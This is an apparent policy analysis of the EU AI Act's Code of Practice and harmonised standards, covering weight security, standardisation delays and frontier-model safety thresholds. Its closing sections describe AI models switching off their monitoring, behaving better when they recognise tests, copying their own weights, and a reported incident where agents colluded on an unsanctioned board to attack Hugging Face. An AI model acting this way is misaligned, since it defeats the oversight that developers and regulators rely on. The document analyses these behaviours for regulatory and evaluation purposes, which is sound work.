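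Measure 8.1 was already the most detailed of the three. A checklist suits it because an outsider can verify who reports to whom. A checklist for an adequate budget or a healthy culture is harder to write, so the measures that depend most on the word "appropriate" gained less detail.

The Signatory Taskforce offers a quicker way to clarify the Code. The AI Office set it up in early 2026 to help signatories apply the Code consistently, and chairs it. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses in a company's framework cover cases where it may advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The argument for them is that another dangerous model adds little risk if a similar one is already available.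 If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the acceptable level of risk for all.

The AI Office told the signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This rules out routine use, but companies must now interpret "exceptional" as well as "appropriate". The AI Office also explained at the meeting how analysing people's use of a released model can help monitor its risks. Signatories can at least raise such questions directly with their regulator, whereas data controllers waited more than five years for the CJEU's first ruling on the scope of their security duties.

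### Are the model weights protected well enough?

In this invented example, a company has trained a powerful model but has not yet released it. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, are on servers in two data centres. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The company encrypts the files and requires a two-step login, but 300 employees can open them, and researchers have made unrecorded test copies.

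Under the Act alone, the company must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The security chief thinks the protection is adequate, because the weights are as secure as the company's source code, which nobody has ever stolen. The head of research disagrees, because a foreign intelligence service would want the weights far more than the source code. Article 55 does not settle this, because it does not specify which attackers the company must be able to resist.

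The clinic's calculation would not help much either. The harm from a stolen model depends on who has it and what they do with it, and there is little history of such thefts to base a probability on.

Under the Code, the company first checks whether the security commitment applies to its model. The commitment does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The company's model is more capable, so the company must set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its measures should stop.

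The goal must cover outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. Samwald and colleagues assume that such a group spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with its own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, an industrial spy or the model itself if it tries to copy its weights elsewhere.

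The company then compares its security with the measures in an appendix to the Code. Six of them show how this works.

| Measure in the Code | What the company has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Register of every device and location that holds the weights | Records of the two data centres only | Falls short |
| Alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device | None | Falls short |
| Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated security chip | Strong encryption, with the keys in a file on a server | Falls short |
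| Access only for people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months | Access for 300 people, last checked 14 months ago | Falls short |
| Hardware that protects the weights while the model is running, "as appropriate" | None | Open to argument |
| Frequent attempts by hired testers to break in, "as appropriate" | One attempt, two years ago | Probably falls short, but "frequent" is open to argument |

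The company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in its model report. The security chief could therefore keep the keys somewhere other than a dedicated chip, but would have to explain to the AI Office why they were equally safe there.

The Code is therefore clear about the basic weaknesses. Neither the security chief nor the head of research could defend the unrecorded copies. Eight years of decisions have made the GDPR roughly as clear, but under the Code the company gets a list before an incident and doesn't have to infer one from other companies' fines.

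It is harder to show that the improved security would stop the attackers in the Security Goal. The company could hire ten professionals for several months and see whether they get in. If such a team would succeed one time in five, a single exercise would miss the weakness 80% of the time, and three independent exercises would all miss it about half the time. The Code also does not specify what chance of a successful attack is acceptable.

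The head of research's original objection also still applies. The Security Goal must include "other expected threat actors" in view of the model's capabilities, but the company decides whether these include an intelligence service. If they do, the listed measures may be far from sufficient. The Code refers to a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights as guidance for comparison, but does not require companies to meet any particular level of protection described in it.

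The description of the attackers will also become outdated. It specifies people, time and money but not their AI tools, and ten professionals with capable AI agents can do much more in a few months than they could when the Code came out in July 2025. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, which is slow compared with the progress of these tools.

### Does following the Code create a presumption of conformity?

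Published accounts disagree about the legal effect of following the Code. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), complying with the Code gives signatories a presumption of conformity with the matching requirements of the AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that only harmonised standards create this presumption and that the Code cannot discharge a duty.

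*Regulating AI Agents* is wrong on this point. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on" a code "to demonstrate compliance", whereas compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity". The Commission draws the same contrast in its guidelines, and in its FAQ on standards it calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". The Code's opening page states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

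The difference would matter if someone stole the weights in the example after the company had adopted every measure on the list. If the list were a harmonised standard covering the duty, the AI Office would have to prove that the protection was inadequate. Under the Code, the company can use its adherence as evidence, but it still has to show that it complied with the duty. The AI Office could find that the company had kept its commitments and still conclude that it should have prepared for a stronger attacker.

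Signatories do get favourable treatment, which makes the mistake easy to make. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, and may count their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith.

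*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopaedia article, says that regulators will assume that providers following the Code meet the legal requirements. The AI Office may do so in practice, but this would be enforcement policy, which the Commission can change. A provider could not rely on it in court as it could on a legal presumption.

### Signatories and everyone else

The number of signatories varies between sources. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter item from early 2026, gives 29, while the European Commission lists 21 companies plus xAI. The total matters less than it seems, because the Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk.

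Most of the leading American developers have signed at least the safety and security chapter. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out how its work fits the Code shortly before enforcement began. Meta is missing from the Commission's list of signatories, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If any of these companies places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55 applies to it as it does to signatories. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

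In its guidelines, the Commission expects a company that has not signed the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet each duty. It suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

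Providers that don't sign the Code don't have to use its tiers, model reports or five-day deadline for reporting a stolen model, as long as they can justify what they do instead. But if they carried out the suggested gap analysis, they would have to compare their protection of model weights with the Code's list of measures and explain every difference to the AI Office.

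## How have the AI Act's first harmonised standards fared?

For high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting tools, EU legislators planned a full set of harmonised standards instead of a code of practice. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas. By early December 2026, providers could rely on one standard, and legislators had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain.

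### From a request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission, which the standards bodies may refuse. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for the AI Act, M/593, and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. The request covers ten areas: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a provider must complete before selling a system).

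Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts in working groups. European Commission officials may attend and explain the law, but they do not write the text or vote on it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into the process, that seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers, including five from the AI Office unit that oversees the Act's implementation.

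A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. A formal vote on the revised text normally follows, and CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. It carries the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and published its reference in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the reference.

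One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole route. It covers the quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which a provider ensures that its AI systems comply.

| Step | EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21's working group on operational aspects |
| Public enquiry | Announced in October 2025; German consultation open until 20 April 2026 |
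| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Reference in the Official Journal takes effect | 14 October 2026 |

The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and the German one from DIN (2026), Germany's standards body.

### Two missed deadlines

The original deadline for all ten areas was 30 April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's scientists, attributes the slow progress to disagreement about which new documents to write and what each should cover.

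In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the drafts' structure and scope, and how the drafts fitted together. Four months later the European Commission replaced its request. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, kept the ten areas, aligned the instructions with the final text of the Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

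That deadline was only ten weeks away. M/613 also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan would have been due about a week before the finished standards. The Commission had just reviewed the drafts, so it must have known the timetable was unrealistic.

CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025, after missing the second deadline too. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A standard can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry vote is positive, and the experts then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

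This saves time but weakens quality control. Suppose a consumer group notices during the enquiry that a draft on human oversight includes no test of whether the overseer can stop the system. The drafters could normally add one before the formal vote. Under the exceptional procedure, the standard could be published without the test, and companies could use that version until it was replaced. CEN-CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

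EN 18286 was probably not one of the six drafts, because it was about to enter its enquiry when the boards met. CEN and CENELEC adopted it more than 14 months after the original deadline. The other nine areas still had no cited standard in late October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

EN 18286 took about 11 months from the start of its enquiry to reach the Official Journal. A draft that entered its enquiry in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would reach the Official Journal in November 2027, a few weeks before the first high-risk duties apply. Skipping the formal vote might shorten the process. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

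### What the delay did to the law

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The only standard available to providers on that date would have been EN 18286, which was three weeks old and not yet cited. The amendment that postponed the duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement. In a recital to the amendment, the European Union attributes a "heavier than expected" compliance burden to delays in preparing the standards and to member states' delays in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Better drafting in JTC 21 would not have fixed the member states' delays.

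In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin a set number of months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Legislators removed the link to the Commission's confirmation and made the two final dates the start dates. Companies can now plan for a known date, but the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

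Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards or deliver inadequate ones. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that it had no plans to do so yet but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies understand the duty but would not give them the presumption of conformity.

The presumption from EN 18286 has no practical use yet either. The duty to run a quality management system is among those postponed, so no authority can fine a provider for breaching it until December 2027. It will take longer to learn how much protection the standard gives a company in a dispute.

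### Why existing standards were not enough

Adopting an existing standard for quality management or AI management would have been faster than writing EN 18286. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on AI management systems. The Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and the aim of its management system differ from those of the Act.

According to the Joint Research Centre, international standards on AI tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses them, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a biased CV-sorting tool may pose little risk to its vendor if the employers who buy it are satisfied, because the applicants it rejects are not the vendor's customers. ISO/IEC 27001 has the same weakness when used as a guide to the GDPR.

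The British standards body BSI (2026) compared the Act's requirements for quality management with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management. Neither standard covers reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or having a strategy for complying with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls for managing data, but organisations can choose which of its controls to apply.

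EN 18286 fills these gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard gives requirements and guidance to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped draft it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a way to turn legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified.

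A verifiable process is useful because an auditor can check, for example, whether a vendor has a procedure for reporting serious incidents and whether staff followed it. But a vendor could have a well-run quality management system and still sell a tool that overlooks half of the suitable applicants. The standards on accuracy, robustness and data, which cover the tool itself, are among those still missing.

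### How precise should a standard be?

The Commission assesses draft standards against a checklist, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, that is strict on paper. A standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This last criterion fits badly with EN 18286, the first standard to reach the Official Journal. EN 18286 is one of the standards least concerned with the product, because the Act's own duty on quality management is about how a company organises itself.

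The Joint Research Centre asks for less. It wants standards to set out clear criteria, and notes that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. It also warns against including many requirements, especially abstract ones. But it accepts in several areas that a general standard may be unable to settle the details for every system.

| Area | What the standard should settle | What it may have to leave to the provider |
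|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The process, the outcomes to achieve and the criteria for testing safeguards | Which safeguards to use |
| Record keeping | A minimum set of data, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions; how to plan and test logging | The full list of events to record |
| Human oversight | How to select, build and test oversight measures | Which measures to use |
| Accuracy | Criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds; how to measure and report | The metrics and thresholds |
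| Robustness | Criteria for choosing measures; the conditions for testing | Which techniques to use and, for some systems, how to measure the result |

The reason is the range of systems that the Act treats as high-risk. The same standard on human oversight has to work for software that scores exams and for an AI component in a surgical robot. A teacher can take a day to reconsider a grade, but a surgeon may have less than a second to override the robot, so no single required response time would suit both.

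M/613 also defines "state of the art" for the drafters as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and is accepted as good practice. It need not include the latest experimental research. This is much less demanding than the definition in the Code of Practice, which places the state of the art at the forefront of research. A hiring tool therefore has to meet a less demanding requirement than the frontier model inside it. That makes some sense, because standards take years to write and can only record methods that many experts already accept.

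### Robustness as a test case

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much one of these requirements, robustness, leaves open. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it contains no metrics or thresholds. A technical report on neural networks, which CEN and CENELEC adopted from ISO and IEC, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do.

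A more modest definition of robustness is that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. An engineer still has to know which changes count as small, which output matters and how stable it has to be. Tamponi and colleagues divide this into two questions, robustness *of* what and robustness *to* what.

The first part is the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, keeping harmful videos out matters more than letting every harmless one through. For a system that detects shoplifters, a shop may accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer thefts. If bad lighting makes both systems flag more, the filter might still do its job while the shoplifting system leads staff to stop innocent customers.

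The second part is the set of disturbances that the system must withstand. A self-driving car has to cope with people tampering with road signs, but deliberate attacks may be irrelevant to a forecast of how a virus will spread. A system that reads medical scans may have to cope with a different scanner, a larger patient or a lower dose of radiation. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model, and that those disturbances determine which tests make sense.

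They conclude that general standards alone are unlikely to be enough and propose several layers. General standards would set out principles and define terms. Standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks and suitable methods. A public repository would hold benchmarks and examples, and providers could add new methods to it without waiting for the next edition of a standard.

Tamponi and colleagues' paper is a conceptual analysis and did not test whether engineers make worse choices when they work from a general standard. The drafts they criticised could also still change. But M/613 supports their main point, because it requires standards to cover at least a range of technical options that a provider can assess for its own system, and they found that the planned standards did not yet do this.

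A drawback of the proposed repository is that its methods would carry no presumption of conformity unless the Commission had cited them. A provider could choose between an up-to-date method with little legal protection and an older one with more. Even with a standard specific to medical scans, somebody would have to decide how large a drop in performance is tolerable when a hospital changes its scanner. Specialists are better placed than a general committee to decide this, but they would still be judging how much risk is acceptable.

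### One clause and two CV-sorting tools

A standard that simply repeated M/613's clause on accuracy would prescribe a process without setting a threshold. The clause instructs the standards bodies to ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their metrics and levels. Providers must also validate that these are effective, taking account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The finished standards may add detail.

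In this invented example, two vendors test their tools on the same 1,000 applications, of which 100 come from suitable applicants.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants accepted | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 880 of 900 | 765 of 900 |
| All applications sorted correctly | 93% | 85.5% |

Vendor A selects a metric, the share of all applications that its tool sorts correctly, and declares 93%. Vendor B selects the share of suitable applicants that its tool accepts, and declares 90%. Both have selected a metric, declared a level and measured it reliably. But a tool that rejected everybody would score 90% on Vendor A's metric, and Vendor A's tool rejects half of the suitable applicants. An employer comparing the two figures might still buy from Vendor A.

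The requirement to validate the metric should catch this, because a competent assessor would object that Vendor A's figure hides the people the tool harms. If Vendor A then switched to Vendor B's metric, it would have to declare 50%, which would make its problem obvious. This is an advantage over the GDPR, under which the clinic in the earlier example could choose its own indicator of success without declaring it to anyone.

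But the clause contains no minimum. Most assessors would probably reject a tool that finds 50% of suitable applicants, though they could reasonably disagree about one that finds 80%. For hiring tools, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the first outsider to question the figure may be an authority investigating a complaint.

Standards bodies could set a minimum. M/613 allows them to set metrics and defined levels for certain kinds of system "where justified", and the Joint Research Centre mentions work on accuracy standards for language and computer-vision systems. For a hiring tool, the standards bodies would have to decide how many suitable applicants it may lawfully overlook. That question is partly about fairness and the labour market, so technical expertise alone cannot answer it, and it matters who sits on the committee.

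### Are harmonised standards law?

Private organisations write harmonised standards, and companies need not follow them. But the Court of Justice of the EU has treated these standards as part of EU law in two judgments.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked after its builder used crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether it could interpret the European standard for the stone. The CJEU held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. One of its reasons was that the Commission closely monitors how standards bodies draft such standards.

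If two national courts disagree about what EN 18286 requires, either can now ask the CJEU, as the Bulgarian court did about "appropriate" security measures. A standard that repeats the law's vague wording could therefore leave companies waiting for the CJEU's slow case law, which the standard was supposed to help them avoid.

Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell copies. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and it had refused. The CJEU ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to find out what the law is. The Commission acknowledges the ruling in M/613.

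In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission interprets the judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard has no legal effects until its reference appears in the Official Journal. On this reading, anyone could request EN 18286 from the Commission starting in October 2026, but not the drafts in the other nine areas. DIN sold copies of the EN 18286 draft from €149.80, although it generally lets people read drafts online for free while an enquiry is open. The technical report on robustness is also outside the judgment if the Commission has not cited it. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because copyright restricts access to the official one.

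### The dispute over who writes them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, that a few large companies dominated the work.

The group based its complaint on the two judgments. It argued that if harmonised standards are law, the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

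The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This finding and the Observatory's 55% could both be right, because the Observatory counted consultants with companies, while some consultants may have described themselves as independents in the survey. Membership may also have changed between the two counts.

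Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission said it held no official statistics of its own.

Counting the experts from each group would not measure the group's influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. But an expert whose employer pays for two days a week on a draft can do more than a volunteer who joins one call a month. EU grants help to narrow this gap. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this has to cover all their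 work on standards, not only on AI. The small drafting group of October 2025 probably widened the gap again, since it drew on experts who were already active.

The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for having many engineers from industry on the committee, but a weaker one for keeping their employers' names secret, particularly when the committee may have to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable.

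The Commission defended keeping drafts and minutes secret by arguing that they are not yet law and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The first argument follows from its narrow reading of *Public.Resource.Org*. But the experts have already made the important choices by the time a standard becomes law. The public can comment at the enquiry, although the acceleration measures may leave those comments for a later version of the standard.

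The outcome came on 27 November 2026. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission, rather than the private bodies that run the committee, to use its position to make the process more transparent. The Commission had stressed that CEN and CENELEC follow their own internal rules. Her request is not binding.

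It arrived six weeks after the reference to EN 18286 took effect, but most of the other standards were still in preparation, so the Commission could still apply it to them. According to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, the Commission has also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs the whole procedure, which gives it a chance to change the rules for all standards.

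## Could a harmonised standard say when a frontier model is safe enough?

JTC 21 is not writing a standard for frontier models, because the Commission has not asked for one and wants to test the Code of Practice first. In November 2025, Bertuzzi gave 2030 as the earliest date for legal certainty. Bertuzzi also warned that technical advances and legal changes could make the standards less relevant.

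The Commission has kept to this plan. Its priorities for 2026 included procedural rules for GPAI models, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. By late 2026 it had still not requested standards for these models.

The 2030 date is therefore already hard to meet. EN 18286, the only finished standard, reached the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission's first request. At that pace, a frontier standard requested in January 2027 would be ready in June 2030.

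Whether the Commission may wait to request standards for GPAI models depends on the words "as applicable" in Article 40(2) of the Act. The Commission must request standards "without undue delay" for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties of GPAI providers. In Article 40(1), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the same words only indicate which rules the presumption of conformity covers, namely the high-risk requirements for high-risk systems and the GPAI duties for models. If they mean the same in Article 40(2), the Commission must request standards for models too. But they could also let it decide whether and when such standards would be useful, and the Commission has acted as if they do. The Act sets no date, so even on the stricter reading somebody would have to judge how much delay is "undue".

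Article 40(2) is firmer on another subject. It expressly tells the Commission to ask for work on the energy-efficient development of GPAI models.

### Four kinds of standard

A standard can define terms, prescribe a process, describe a test or set a pass mark. Each needs more knowledge than the one before.

| Kind of standard | What exists for frontier models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The Code's glossary | Agreement on borderline cases |
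| Process | The Code's rules on frameworks, reports and responsibilities | Evidence that companies following the process release safer models |
| Test method | Many tests by companies and outside evaluators, with no common protocol | Knowledge of how well the results predict behaviour outside the test |
| Performance threshold | Risk tiers that each company sets for itself | An agreed measure of the risk, and a decision on how much of it to accept |

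Vocabulary is the easiest part to standardise, since experts mainly have to agree on what terms mean. The Code already describes loss of control, for example, but the drafters of a standard would still have to decide whether the term covers an AI agent that switches off one log during an otherwise normal task.

Process standards are also feasible. The European Commission's October 2026 report on who is responsible for risk inside a company ends with a checklist that an auditor could use almost unchanged. Other parts of the Code need similar work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code gives "insufficient operational guidance" on turning its risk tiers into a working risk management system. A standard could supply that guidance, but two companies could follow it equally well and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

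For test methods, the AI Office is still collecting expert opinion. It has already held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, announces another for January 2027. Its subject is embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with roughly the access of an employee. The AI Office wants to know, among other things:

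- whether evaluators should see training data, internal logs and models that the company uses only itself
- how long they should stay, and who settles disputes about what they may examine
- what they may publish, and on what grounds the company may delay or redact it

A standard on embedded evaluation would have to answer all of these questions. The EU is also paying for more testing capacity. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that the consultancy's programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. Auditors would then need pass/fail criteria, which would have to come from a performance threshold.

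### Why other industries can set thresholds

Many product standards contain thresholds. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, compared some of them with what was available for AI. They wrote in March 2024, before the Act was in force and more than a year before the Code, and used GPT-4 as their example of a GPAI model. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the comparison still shows what a threshold depends on.

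One of Pouget and Zuhdi's examples is IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. It sorts safety functions into four levels according to the risk if they fail, and lists the measures for each level. For equipment in continuous use, the highest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can work towards such a figure because they can test each component separately and calculate how reliable the whole machine will be. They cannot do this with a neural network. Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine learning systems to the human body rather than to an engine, and note that the standard's 2010 software section recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems.

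Their other example is the Commission's own specification for medical tests that detect infections such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should carry them out, what to record and the score a test must reach. The drafters could be this exact partly because a laboratory can try a new test on blood samples whose infection status it already knows. Nobody has a collection of frontier models known to be safe or dangerous on which to try out an evaluation.

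A frontier model also has no single intended use, whereas conventional risk management starts from one. Pouget and Zuhdi report that by March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices had received the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU product rules. No standard covered AI in such devices, but regulators were comfortable because most of the devices did one narrow task with well-understood data. The lack of standards matters more for a model that can write software, give medical advice and run a marketing campaign.

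Even with a good measure, someone has to choose the threshold. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belonged in the democratic process. Deciding what chance of a large-scale disaster is acceptable seems at least as political as deciding what level of bias is acceptable in a hiring tool.

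### A clause for protecting the weights

Two invented clauses show how much a standard depends on having something to measure. The first builds on the Code's list of security measures, which includes alerts when someone copies model weights to an unmanaged device.

> The provider shall detect any attempt to copy model weights to an unregistered device and alert a security officer within 15 minutes. An assessor shall make 60 unannounced attempts with a dummy file, using at least ten different routes. The provider passes if it detects all 60 in time.

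An engineer would know what to build, and two assessors who followed the same plan would probably reach the same verdict. The number of attempts has a statistical basis. If the company's system missed 5% of attempts and each attempt was independent, its chance of passing would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

The drafters could also justify the 15-minute limit. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the company's fastest outside connection carries one gigabyte a second. Copying the weights would take about 33 minutes, so an alert after 15 minutes would leave time to cut the connection. A company with a faster connection would need a shorter limit, and the standard could give a formula for setting it.

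A company might meet the clause by catching every copy sent over the network, yet miss an employee who walks out with a hard drive, if the assessor did not try that route. Sixty attempts by an assessor are also weak evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do. The clause tests only one safeguard, and a company would need to meet many such clauses before anyone could call its security adequate. But drafters could write those clauses too, and add routes as attackers find them.

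### A clause for loss of control

The obvious way to write the second clause is to limit the risk directly.

> The provider shall not release a model if the probability that it escapes human control and causes serious harm within a year is above 1 in 10,000.

No assessor could apply a criterion stated as a probability, because no instrument or record of past cases gives that probability. The drafters would have to replace the criterion with something observable.

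> In 10,000 simulated tasks that give the model an opportunity to switch off its monitoring, the model shall not do so once.

This version looks as testable as the clause on weights. Its first weakness is that a model could pass the test and still fail often in use. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so 10,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If customers' agents met a million similar opportunities a day, a model that passed could still switch off its monitoring 300 times a day. The assessor would need about three million trials without a failure to show that this would probably happen less than once a day.

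A company with enough computers could run three million trials, but making them resemble real use would be harder. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better in it than it would in real use. More trials of the same kind would then only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in simulations.

The model's behaviour may also change after the test. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses and can revise. They cite research on "runtime behavioural drift", a gradual change in how an agent operates as its interactions accumulate. They also point out that an agent's explanation of its own reasoning may be plausible but untrue, so an assessor cannot rely on asking it why it did something. They conclude more generally that regulation that depends on people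 foreseeing and controlling risks may become increasingly unworkable.

Agents can also affect one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Ten thousand separate tasks with one agent each could not have tested for this kind of interaction.

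Even if the drafters solve all of these problems, the clause still fails. To set a pass mark, they would need to know how often a model switching off its monitoring leads to the disaster they fear, and nobody knows that. One model might switch off its monitoring in a thousand tasks only because the monitor slowed it down, and do no harm. Another might do it once and use the opportunity to copy itself elsewhere. The link is direct for theft of a model's weights, because a thief has to copy the file to steal it.

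| | Protecting the weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor counts | Copies that the company failed to detect | Occasions when the model switched off its monitoring |
| Resemblance to the real event | Close, for the routes tested | Uncertain, especially if the model recognises the test |
| Basis for the pass mark | The time needed to copy the file | None agreed |
| Link to serious harm | A thief has to copy the file | Unknown |

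Drafters could avoid the conversion by asking whether the model can escape control at all. If it fails every task that an escape would require, such as obtaining passwords or setting up a new server, its intentions matter much less. The Code's tiers depend on capabilities for a similar reason. But once a model passes, the company has to rely on safeguards, and the question of how much risk remains comes back.

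Some of those safeguards could have clauses like the one on weights. For example, a standard might require a company to be able to stop every running copy of a model within ten minutes, and an assessor could time it. This would help only if somebody notices that the model needs to be stopped.

### Can evaluators keep up with the models?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

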